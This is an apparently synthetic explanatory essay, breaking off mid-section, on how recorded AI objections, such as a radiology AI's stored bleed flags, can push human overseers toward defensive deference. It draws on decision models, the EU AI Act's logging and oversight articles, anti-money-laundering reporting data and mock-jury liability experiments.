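# How recorded AI objections affect whether human overseers defer

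## What a recorded AI objection is and why people might follow it

A recorded objection is a stored statement by an AI system that it disagrees with a decision a person has made or is about to make. These statements accumulate wherever software checks decisions that people formally make, including in hospitals, courts, cockpits and social media moderation teams. They help people later find out what went wrong. They may also change the decision, because a person who overrides a recorded objection knows that others can read it afterwards.

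Suppose a radiologist reads a head scan after a patient's fall, sees no bleeding, and drafts a normal report. Software that analyses the same images marks a small region near the skull as a probable bleed. She looks again, judges the mark to be a scanner artefact, and signs the report. The hospital archives both readings. Probably nobody will open the file if the patient recovers, but if the patient returns the next day with a bleed, whoever opens it will find that the software marked the spot and the doctor dismissed the mark.

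Hospitals differ on whether to keep such marks. Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout* that some institutions permanently keep AI findings on their archived images. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Bulletin* (2023) described a group at Emory University that agreed a physician should review any incidental finding the AI makes in a live case. The group could not agree on whether to store findings that a radiologist had rejected.

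The radiologist is the overseer, the person with authority to accept, change or reject an AI system's proposals or objections. When she signs the normal report, she overrides the AI, which means she decides against its recommendation or objection. Overseers can correct an AI's mistakes only if they can override it.

Oversight is meaningful when the person has the knowledge, authority and freedom to change the outcome, and uses them when the evidence calls for it. Legal definitions tend to require only knowledge and authority. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a Colorado statute on facial recognition that requires trained reviewers with authority to alter the decision, and European data-protection guidance that calls for "authority and competence" to change it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) require more.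 Their effective overseer has causal power over the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions", meaning aims that suit the role. A radiologist who orders a second scan only to protect her own record arguably meets every condition except the last.

### Three reasons for giving way

Now change the ending. The software marks the region, and the radiologist replaces her normal report with "possible bleed, repeat the scan".

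She may have changed her mind because the mark made her look again at a corner of the image she had passed over quickly, where she found a faint bright line. Even without seeing anything new, she could sensibly move towards the software's reading if she knows it is usually right about scans like this one. Warranted deference means following the AI because, given all the evidence, it is more likely to be right. A sincere change of mind can still be a mistake if she overestimates the software.

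Or she may have been saving effort. Her shift is ending, sixty scans are waiting, and accepting the mark takes one click, while checking it takes four minutes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, whether or not anyone could be blamed. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets make such acceptance routine. In Spatola's own research, people using tools that gave direct answers relied on them more over time, and those who had come to rely on them then missed even obvious errors.

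The remaining possibility is that she was protecting herself. She looked again, took her time, and still thinks the mark is an artefact. But she would face no consequences for ordering a needless second scan, and could face serious ones for missing a bleed that the software had marked on file. This is defensive deference, which means following the AI to avoid personal blame even though the overseer's own evidence favours overriding it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may decline to override a system for fear of the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right. The EDPS doesn't measure how often this happens. Its example is the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020, but the advisers in that case had no power to change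 the grades, so it doesn't show people declining to override out of fear.

A repeat scan is defensive if the doctor orders it only because of the consequences she would face for a mistake. Caution alone does not make a choice defensive. A missed bleed can kill, while a repeat scan takes a few hours and exposes the patient to some radiation, so a doctor who thinks only of the patient will order one even when a bleed is fairly unlikely.

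All three motives produce the same visible result, one mark and one changed report. The rate at which overseers follow the AI is the easiest figure to count, but it cannot separate the motives. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-generated suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. The EDPS treats this as automation bias, but a radiologist who studied the image carefully and trusted the software too much would have made the same errors as one who barely looked.

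A better test would show radiologists the same marks and vary only whether the mark disappears when the radiologist signs or stays on file beside her name, with half the scans in each condition. The experimenters would also collect her confidential estimate of the chance of a bleed, before and after she sees the mark, and time how long she spends on the marked region. The three motives predict different results.

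| Measurement | Changed belief | Saved effort | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential estimate after the mark | Moves towards the AI | Rests on little checking | Stays near her first reading |
| Time on the marked region | Often long | Short, and shorter under a heavy workload | Often long |
| Deleting the mark at signature | Little effect | Little effect | She follows the AI less |
| Making the check quicker | Little effect | She accepts fewer wrong marks | Little effect |
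| A credible promise of no blame | Little effect | Little effect | She follows the AI less |

The comparison could hide two opposing effects of storing a mark. The doctor may follow a stored mark because she fears the record, but she may also look harder because somebody could ask her about it, which should lead her to accept fewer wrong marks. The overall rate of following could then stay the same. The confidential estimates would help reveal this. They would also help in the most likely real case, where a tired doctor partly believes the mark and partly fears the record.

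### Why organisations keep the record

The most obvious purpose is to investigate harm. When the patient comes back with a bleed, the hospital needs to know whether the software caught it, whether the mark reached the radiologist, and what she did next. Lawyers will want to know too. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial on AI records as evidence, points out that litigation and audits can begin before regulators' deadlines.

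Records also expose rubber-stamping, where a person approves everything without real review. A thousand approvals with no overrides may mean that the software is very good, or that the reviewer isn't checking its decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends that they record and analyse all overrides, track how often they occur, and audit a sample of decision logs. It also suggests giving operators simulated anomalies to see whether they respond. When failures occur, the checklist calls for systemic reviews, "not scapegoating".

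The software's makers can improve it only if they hear about its errors. Carey, in *ECR*, reports a discussion of this at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, where Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, estimated that users see discrepancies in up to 5 to 10 per cent of their reports, many of them harmless, and said that very few people publish them. Some in the audience worried that a hospital might use a recorded disagreement against the radiologist. Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases. He said the AI has a problem if a whole department keeps disagreeing with it, but that a radiologist who keeps disagreeing alone may be the one at fault. This is only partly reassuring, because the department's best reader could also disagree alone and would show up in the same statistics as its worst.

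### What the EU AI Act requires

There is also a legal reason to keep records. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Three of its articles are directly relevant to recorded objections.

The first concerns logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor it after it reaches the market, and follow its operation in use. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, must have logs that identify the people who verify results. The article does not expressly require a system that reads scans to log overrides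 or the overseer's reasons.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of writing that bias into a statute. Article 14 does not mention overseers who check carefully, disagree, and defer out of fear.

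The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, also has duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and cooperate with the authorities. "Support" is perhaps the only word in these articles that could be read as requiring deployers to protect an honest override, but Article 26 does not specify what it includes.

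None of these duties binds the radiologist's hospital yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products under Annex I. National Law Review notes that medical devices belong to the later group.

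The technical detail is also unsettled. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. As in Article 12, only the draft's part on biometric identification has a heading for the people involved in review.

### Outputs, overrides and reasons

A hospital can keep three kinds of log about the same scan. An output log records the region the software marked, the probability it gave and the model version. An override log records what a person did about that output, with their name and the time, and a reason log records why they did it.

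Output logs are the most common kind of record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, and proposes adding oversight checkpoints and a record of who was responsible for the final decision. Some security guidance already includes part of this. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which audit logs of security-critical AI actions should record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision.

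One of ComplexDiscovery's model essays, written to be argued against, observes that a name and a timestamp can prove that a human approved something, but not how long they looked at it. Similarly, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the legal duty to record and still fail as evidence that effective oversight was possible.

Explaining a disagreement in writing takes time. Kusterbeck reports a malpractice lawyer's advice that emergency physicians document and explain any disagreement with a computer's reading. Parikh and Lexa describe radiologists who now do this when they reject what they believe is an AI's false alarm, and warn that the practice slows the work and causes resentment.

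The gap matters most when someone reviews the file after a bad outcome. If the hospital keeps only the software's outputs and the radiologist's overrides, the reviewer will find the software's evidence in some detail but not the radiologist's reasons for overriding it, which may have been excellent.

It also matters who that reader is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses detecting brain bleeds as a running example and describes several layers of oversight. A senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for decline in the AI's performance, and a compliance officer can require retraining. These people can use all three logs, and they mostly look for patterns. A regulator may want the output logs to see whether a product is dangerous, and the override logs to see whether anyone was really overseeing it. A court is likely to want everything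 about one patient, including the written reasons, which can help either side.

A manager who tracks override rates across a department will see the hundreds of overrides that turned out well, while a malpractice court sees a single case, brought because a patient was harmed. An overseer who imagines a court reading her file therefore has more to fear than one who imagines it in a quarterly report, even though the entries are the same.

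### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about recorded objections runs as follows.

1. People blame an overseer more for a harmful override than for an equally harmful mistake made in agreement with the AI.
2. Overseers anticipate this.
3. They change their decisions because of it, and follow objections that their own evidence tells them to override.
4. The change makes oversight worse.

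The first premise is that there is a blame asymmetry, meaning a difference between the blame for a mistake made against the AI and the blame for an equally costly mistake made with it. AJMC (2026) offers some support, reporting that mock jurors can see a radiologist as more liable for departing from an AI that correctly detected a haemorrhage. The premise also implies that following the AI gives cover, meaning protection from blame when its recommendation proves wrong. That cover may be weak, since Crootof and colleagues note that a physician who accepts an algorithm's wrong diagnosis is still more likely to be liable than the algorithm's developer. But the argument only requires that following the AI carry less risk of blame than overriding it.

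Being protected from other people's blame is also different from feeling less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone while an AI left them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two, four and six did not differ significantly. A radiologist who sees an AI's mark on a scan still has a real choice, so following the mark may do little to make her feel less responsible, even if it helps her in court.

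The second premise does not strictly depend on the first, because overseers who fear blame will behave the same way whether or not it ever comes. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The survey shows a general fear of litigation but provides little evidence about stored AI objections in particular.

The main doubt about the third premise is that overseers can respond to fear of blame without deferring. The radiologists who write out why they reject a mark are responding to the record, but they still override the AI. Others may look more closely or ask a colleague. Whether the prospect of blame changes an overseer's decision depends on how sure she is and how much each kind of mistake would harm her.

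The fourth premise doesn't follow from the third either, because if the software is right more often than the radiologist in the cases where they disagree, patients gain when she defers, whatever her motive. Deferring harms patients when she has private information, meaning information about a case that the overseer has and the AI lacks. A consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows* lists what human readers bring to an image: the patient's signs and symptoms, earlier scans, blood tests and tissue reports. Software given only the image has none of this information, and a radiologist who defers defensively doesn't use it.

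One problem is needless stops, where people choose the safe option although going ahead would have done no harm. Here, that means extra scans and delayed discharges. The records can also become misleading. If radiologists stop rejecting wrong marks, the log will contain fewer overrides, and managers and manufacturers may conclude that the software has improved.

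## How a penalty for overriding changes the decision

The third premise was that overseers follow objections they should override given their own evidence, because they expect blame. McLaughlin and Spiess built a small economic model of when this would happen. Its central idea, recommendation-dependent preferences, is that an AI's recommendation can change what a person believes about a case, as any evidence would, and can also change how bad a mistake will be for that person.

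The overseer chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For the radiologist with the marked head scan, the safe action is to order a repeat scan and the risky one is to sign the normal report. The state is good if there is no bleed and bad if there is one. She and the software share some facts about the patient, and each also has a private signal. Hers might be an older scan with the same bright line. She sees the software's signal only as a recommendation, "safe" or "risky", and an objection to signing counts as "safe".

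Two of the four possible results are mistakes, and each has a cost.

| | Good state (no bleed) | Bad state (bleed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action (repeat the scan) | c_I, a needless stop | 0 |
| Risky action (sign the report) | 0 | c_II, a harm |

The organisation bears only the losses in the table. The overseer counts those losses too, but expects a further personal loss if she wrongly overrides the recommendation. If the AI recommends the "safe" option (stopping) but she goes ahead and harm follows, she loses an extra Δ_II. If it recommends the "risky" option (going ahead) but she stops needlessly, she loses an extra Δ_I. She has no extra loss when she makes a mistake by following the AI, so the two Δ terms measure the blame asymmetry.

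### Why the threshold falls

Let p be the chance of harm as she judges it after hearing the recommendation. Going ahead costs p × c_II on average, and stopping costs (1 − p) × c_I. Without any extra blame, she goes ahead when the first is smaller, which means when

p < c_I / (c_I + c_II)

After an objection, a harm costs her c_II + Δ_II. The cost of stopping stays the same, so she now goes ahead only when

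p < c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

Suppose a needless stop is a loss of 1, a harm is a loss of 4, and the extra blame for a harmful override is a loss of 5. The first threshold is then 1/5, or 20 per cent, and the second is 1/10, or 10 per cent. If she puts the chance of harm between the two, she stops although the organisation would do better if she went ahead. At 15 per cent the sums are as follows.

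| | Going ahead | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the organisation | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |
| Cost to the overseer | 0.15 × (4 + 5) = 1.35 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |

She stops, and the organisation loses 0.25 on average each time. This is defensive deference, because the 15 per cent already includes everything she learned from the objection.

One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples helps to separate what an overseer learns from an objection from her fear of blame. The overseer and the AI each see one clue, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and harm follows if the two clues add up to at least 1. The AI recommends stopping when its own clue is above one half. Without the AI, an overseer with a clue of 0.15 would put the chance of harm at 15 per cent and go ahead. The AI's objection doubles her estimate to 30 per cent, so she is right to stop. An overseer with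 a clue of 0.075 moves from 7.5 to 15 per cent and stops only because she fears blame. With the costs above, an objection changes the decision of every overseer whose clue lies between 0.05 and 0.2. Two thirds of those changes are warranted deference and one third are defensive.

Extra blame does little damage in this example. The average loss per case is 0.40 when the overseer works alone and 0.20 when she has the AI's recommendations and no extra blame. Extra blame of 5 raises the loss to about 0.21, and even unlimited blame would raise it only to 0.225. The AI has half of the relevant information, so an overseer who obeys it too often still does far better than she would alone. If its recommendations were coin tosses and overriding them still brought extra blame, the average loss would be about 0.41, slightly worse than with no AI. McLaughlin and Spiess prove in general that extra blame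 never reduces the organisation's losses and that it can make recommendations worse than none. For this reason, they also study an AI that sometimes withholds its advice.

The mirror case is an AI that recommends the risky action, such as software that calls a scan normal when the radiologist suspects a bleed. Now the extra blame falls on a needless stop, and she goes ahead when

p < (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

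If Δ_I were also 5, this threshold would be 6/10, or 60 per cent. At a 40 per cent chance of harm, the organisation's expected loss is 1.60 if the overseer goes ahead and only 0.60 if she stops. But her own expected loss from stopping is 0.6 × 6 = 3.60, so she signs the report. This error is more dangerous than a needless scan but probably rarer, because few people get into trouble for ordering a scan that comes back clean.

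### What the result depends on

In the model, overseers are blamed only for overrides that turn out badly. An overseer who is certain the AI is wrong will therefore override it no matter how heavy the blame would be, and fear of blame matters most when the overseer is unsure.

Other penalties fall on every override, including the correct ones. The radiologists who write out their reasons each time they reject a mark face this kind of penalty. If an override takes time and trouble equivalent to d, the threshold after an objection becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II). With the same values of c_I and c_II as before, d = 0.5 lowers it to 10 per cent. Paperwork half as bad as a needless stop therefore lowers the threshold as much as blame that is worse than the harm itself. If d reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the overseer never overrides, even when she knows that the AI is wrong.

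McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, produces the same choices even without a penalty from other people. The overseer treats the recommendation as her starting point, so she feels a harm as a loss if she could have avoided it by following the recommendation. If she weighs that harm at 2.25 times its actual size, it counts as 9, the same as with blame of 5. Her decisions would look the same in both cases, but a credible promise of no blame would help only the overseer who fears blame.

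The finding that extra blame always wastes money depends on the stronger assumption that the overseer otherwise weighs the two errors as the organisation does, which may not be true. A radiologist under pressure to clear her list might weigh a needless scan at 2.25 instead of 1. Without an objection on file, she would recklessly sign the report at any chance of harm below 36 per cent. Extra blame of 5 would bring her threshold back to 20 per cent. In a hurried department, a recorded objection could therefore correct one bad incentive with another, and whether it overcorrects depends on how strong each incentive is.

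The model also assumes that she knows how reliable the software is. If she overrates it, her 15 per cent is itself too high.

### Why nobody blames the needless stop

The example of the pressured radiologist suggests a remedy, which is to blame the overseer for needless stops as well as harmful overrides. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the losses from these two errors, which is 1 to 4 for the organisation. Extra blame of 5 for harmful overrides makes the overseer's ratio 1 to 9. If she also faced blame of 1.25 for each needless stop, her losses would be 2.25 and 9, which would restore the 1 to 4 ratio and return the threshold to 2.25 / 11.25, or 20 per cent. In general, the blame for needless stops that restores the organisation's threshold is Δ_II × c_I / c_II.

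Organisations rarely penalise people for needless stops, partly because they often can't see them. A harm produces an injured patient, a complaint and perhaps a lawsuit. But when a judge jails a defendant who would have caused no trouble, nobody observes how that person would have behaved if released. A manager who turns down a good applicant never sees the work that person would have done. McLaughlin and Spiess give these cases as reasons to expect Δ_II to be larger than Δ_I, but the difficulty of seeing needless stops also removes the blame that could offset Δ_II.

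Medicine is a little different because a clean repeat scan shows that the first reading was right, and the hospital could count such scans. But a clean result also looks like good luck after a sensible precaution, and an insurer's complaint about an unnecessary test is milder than a malpractice suit. To balance the penalty for overriding, the hospital would have to blame doctors for heeding warnings, which few managers would want to defend.

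An average blame of 1.25 per needless stop is even harder to achieve when few of these stops are discovered. If an organisation discovers only one in fifty, it must assign blame of 62.5 to each one it finds. That is more than twelve times the extra blame for a harmful override, and it would fall only on the people whose needless stops happened to be discovered.

Lowering Δ_II instead brings the threshold back up without blaming anyone for caution. It also avoids a side effect of the balancing blame, which penalizes the overseer heavily for both kinds of error and gives them a strong reason to avoid difficult cases altogether.

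### When objecting is free and silence is risky

The discussion so far has treated the AI's rule for objecting as fixed. In practice, somebody sets how readily the AI objects, and penalties affect that choice too. If a manufacturer expects a lawsuit when its software stays silent before a harm, but no consequences when the software objects needlessly, the obvious response is to make it object more often.

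Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, studied the same problem in banks, which must report transactions they suspect of being money laundering. In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank can then file a report at a small cost. The government sees only whether a report exists, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

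A bank therefore reports even a transaction that looks innocent when

(chance of laundering) × (chance of discovery) × (fine) > (cost of a report)

When fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor. When they are in a middle range, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious, which is what the government wants. Above an upper limit, it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank still pays for the monitoring and the reports.

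The same logic applies to an AI that objects to decisions. Suppose 150 of 1,000 decisions would end in harm, and the AI has a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time for both harmful and harmless decisions. If it objects only when the signal points to harm, it makes 290 objections, of which 120 are right. The chance of harm is then 41 per cent when the AI objects and about 4 per cent when it doesn't. If it objects to all 1,000 decisions, the chance of harm after an objection is 15 per cent, the same as the overseer would have assumed without it.

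Combining the two models gives a result that neither has alone. The table uses the earlier costs and an overseer with no private information.

| AI's objections | Extra blame | Overseer's response | Cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Always goes ahead | 600 |
| Only when the signal points to harm | 0 or 5 | Stops 290 times | 290 |
| Every time | 0 | Always goes ahead | 600 |
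| Every time | 5 | Always stops | 850 |

In the third row she can ignore the objections, so the AI is useless but harmless. In the last row the objections are still uninformative, but overriding one exposes her to blame, so she stops every time and the organisation does worse than it would with no AI. A fair investigator would discount an objection that the software raises for every patient, but a court with one patient's file may never learn that the software also objected in the other 999 cases.

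### Which assumptions carry over from banks to AI

Takáts lists five assumptions behind the result: reports are too short to convey what the bank knows, fines punish only missed cases, the bank is never certain, monitoring costs money, and nobody can check the bank's signal afterwards.

The second assumption seems likely to hold for many AI systems. Takáts makes a related point about product warnings, where a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit but a superfluous one has no easily identifiable victim. The first and last assumptions are less secure. Software can attach a probability to each objection, so the overseer can tell a 4 per cent case from a 41 per cent one. If the log includes that probability, an auditor can also see that the software was objecting at 4 per cent. A manufacturer could still inflate the numbers, but comparing them with actual outcomes would eventually expose this,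 at least for the cases where overseers went ahead.

The costs of monitoring and reporting seem to make a fine less suitable for AI than for a bank. A fine must be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile, but not so high that it becomes worthwhile to report everything. Takáts shows that such a fine exists only if reporting is expensive enough compared with monitoring. With a signal as good as the one above and 15 per cent of cases harmful, a fine can work only if monitoring costs no more than about 2.5 times as much as a report. If reports are free and monitoring is not, no fine works. Banks in Takáts's model must also monitor a transaction before they can report it, while software can print a generic warning without analysing anything.

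For this reason Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee makes the bank pay for the attention that an extra report takes from all the others. Fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more and catch more silent banks anyway. Similarly, when an AI misses a brain bleed, the patient's condition may reveal the miss without any investigation, so even a modest penalty for silence could make the AI object in every case.

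### What happened in banking

Takáts's American data fit the model. Fines from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is suggestive at best, because prosecutions also depend on budgets and priorities, and nobody can measure the volume of laundering well.

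Evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the model, in which stronger incentives improve reporting until they pass the upper limit, but the model is hard to test without knowing where that limit lies. Pressure on an AI's manufacturer could likewise improve the AI's objections for some time before it makes them worse.

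American reporting kept growing in 2025, when financial institutions filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports, about 8 per cent more than the year before (Forvis Mazars, *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, 2026). Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes defensive filing mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners, and quotes a tax-crime investigator: "If everything is important, then nothing is important." Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* forecasts that AI agents will cause a further surge, and the model likewise predicts more reports when they become easier to produce.

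A suspicious activity report that doesn't prompt an investigation may still help with one that began for another reason. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting law, notes that these reports started only 11.7 per cent of investigations by the IRS, the US tax agency. The IRS counters that its criminal investigators use bank filings in nearly all their cases, though that figure also covers the automatic reports of large cash transactions. Recorded objections could likewise become useless to the radiologist at the moment of decision but remain valuable to whoever investigates a missed bleed.

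FinCEN (2025) and the US banking regulators stated that banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, and that a short statement will usually be enough if they choose to. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, a Treasury official had acknowledged banks' complaint that regulators expected more and more paperwork to justify not filing. When justifying a decision not to file takes longer than filing, a bank has a reason to file even if it faces no fine. Similarly, a hospital that requires radiologists to give written reasons for every override, but not for a repeat scan, gives them a reason to order the scan instead of overriding the AI.

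## Whom jurors blame when a doctor overrides AI

The extra blame of 5 in the earlier examples was invented. Malpractice cases are well suited to measuring extra blame, because researchers can describe the same injury to hundreds of people, change only the AI's output, and count how many side with the patient.

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published the closest test of the radiologist's situation in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Each participant read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer, then answered a single question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, meaning the patient or the patient's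 family.

Each participant read one of five versions of the case. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each version.

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
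| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Without error rates, the blame asymmetry was 22.9 percentage points for the bleed (72.9 against 50.0) and 15.2 for the cancer (78.7 against 63.5).

Most of that gap is a penalty for contradicting the AI. Compared with the version without AI, a flag added 16.6 points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer, both statistically significant. The AI's agreement subtracted only 6.3 and 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. But agreement may still protect doctors somewhat, because each group had only about 130 people and the bleed result would also fit a true reduction of nearly 20 points.

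These figures can be used to roughly check the earlier example, where the overseer's loss from a harm was 4 and she went ahead at any chance of harm below 20 per cent. Suppose her loss grows in proportion to her chance of losing the lawsuit. A rise in that chance from 50.0 to 72.9 per cent increases her loss from 4 to 5.8 and lowers her threshold to about 15 per cent. The cancer figures lower it to about 17 per cent. In the example, an invented blame of 5 lowered it to 10 per cent. The penalty would therefore change fewer decisions than the example suggested, unless a recorded flag also makes patients more likely to sue or doctors overestimate the risk.

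### What the jurors may be punishing

Some of the penalty may be for missing the bleed rather than for overriding the AI. A juror could reasonably take the AI's flag as proof that the bleed was visible on the scan, and conclude that a competent radiologist would have seen it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Illinois, on a similar problem that predates AI. It is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality that they can see for themselves once somebody points it out.

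Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a version in which the software examined the scan only after the lawsuit began. If blame rose just as much, the jurors would be responding to the visible bleed. The radiologist has the same reason to fear the flag under either explanation. But if jurors are responding to the visible bleed, hiding the flag from them would protect her very little, because the patient's lawyers could run the software on the scan themselves.

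Older experiments with simpler computer aids also found an asymmetry in blame, but with a different split between protection for following the aid and a penalty for defying it. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose decision turned out badly. Doctors who agreed with the aid, or followed it against their own opinion, received less blame than doctors without one. Doctors who defied it received about as much blame as doctors without one, so the whole asymmetry came from the reduced blame for going along with the aid. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates but predicted the undergraduates' answers accurately, which somewhat supports the second premise, that overseers anticipate blame.

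Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, used a more realistic trial and found a weaker effect. They filmed a malpractice trial about suspected appendicitis and sent it on DVD to a national sample of jury-eligible adults. Their earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), reports a sample of 1,000 people and eight versions of the trial. The doctor's use of an aid made no difference to the verdicts. Jurors sided with him more often if he operated on a patient with many symptoms or did not operate on one with few. But among jurors who found him liable, those who saw him defy the aid wanted a harsher punishment.

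The aid in that trial was the Alvarado score, which adds up a patient's symptoms and test results. Jurors had already heard about the symptoms, so the score gave them little new information. A flag on a brain scan may influence jurors more because few of them can read the scan.

AI advice may also protect a doctor from blame less in court than in an experiment, because a court cannot find software at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Depending on the measure, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 per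 cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI. None of the scenarios involved a doctor overriding AI, but jurors could similarly shift blame from the software to a doctor who followed its bad advice.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

In the bleed case, fewer participants sided with the plaintiff when they were told the AI's error rates. When the AI had flagged the bleed, learning that half of its flags were false alarms lowered the share from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent, slightly below the level without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning that only 1 per cent of its all-clears were wrong lowered the share from 50.0 to 34.0 per cent. In the cancer case, the reductions were 5.6 and 7.1 points, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the two conditions and their outcomes differed in severity.

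In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think "AI is magic" but have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

However, disclosing the AI's error rates helped both the radiologist who contradicted the AI and the one who agreed with it, so much of the asymmetry remained. With the relevant rate disclosed in each version, the gap narrowed from 22.9 to 14.8 points for the bleed but rose from 15.2 to 16.7 for the cancer. In the earlier example, a radiologist who expects the jury to hear the false-alarm rate would return to a threshold of about 20 per cent after a flag. But if she also expects the jury to hear how rarely the AI's all-clears are wrong, her threshold after an all-clear would rise to about 27 per cent. She would then defer less to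 the AI's flags but sign off too readily on scans it had cleared.

It is also odd that telling participants the false-alarm rate helped the radiologist at all. If half of the AI's flags are right, a flagged patient has an even chance of a bleed before anyone considers other evidence. That is far above 20 per cent, so a radiologist would need strong evidence of her own to justify signing a normal report. Participants seem to have treated the 50 per cent as a reason to distrust the AI, but it is also a strong reason to repeat the scan. The team did not test a more accurate AI. If only one flag in twenty were false, telling jurors so might well hurt her defence.

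### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, the team published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, this time changing what the radiologist did. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed to rule out a brain bleed before giving the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

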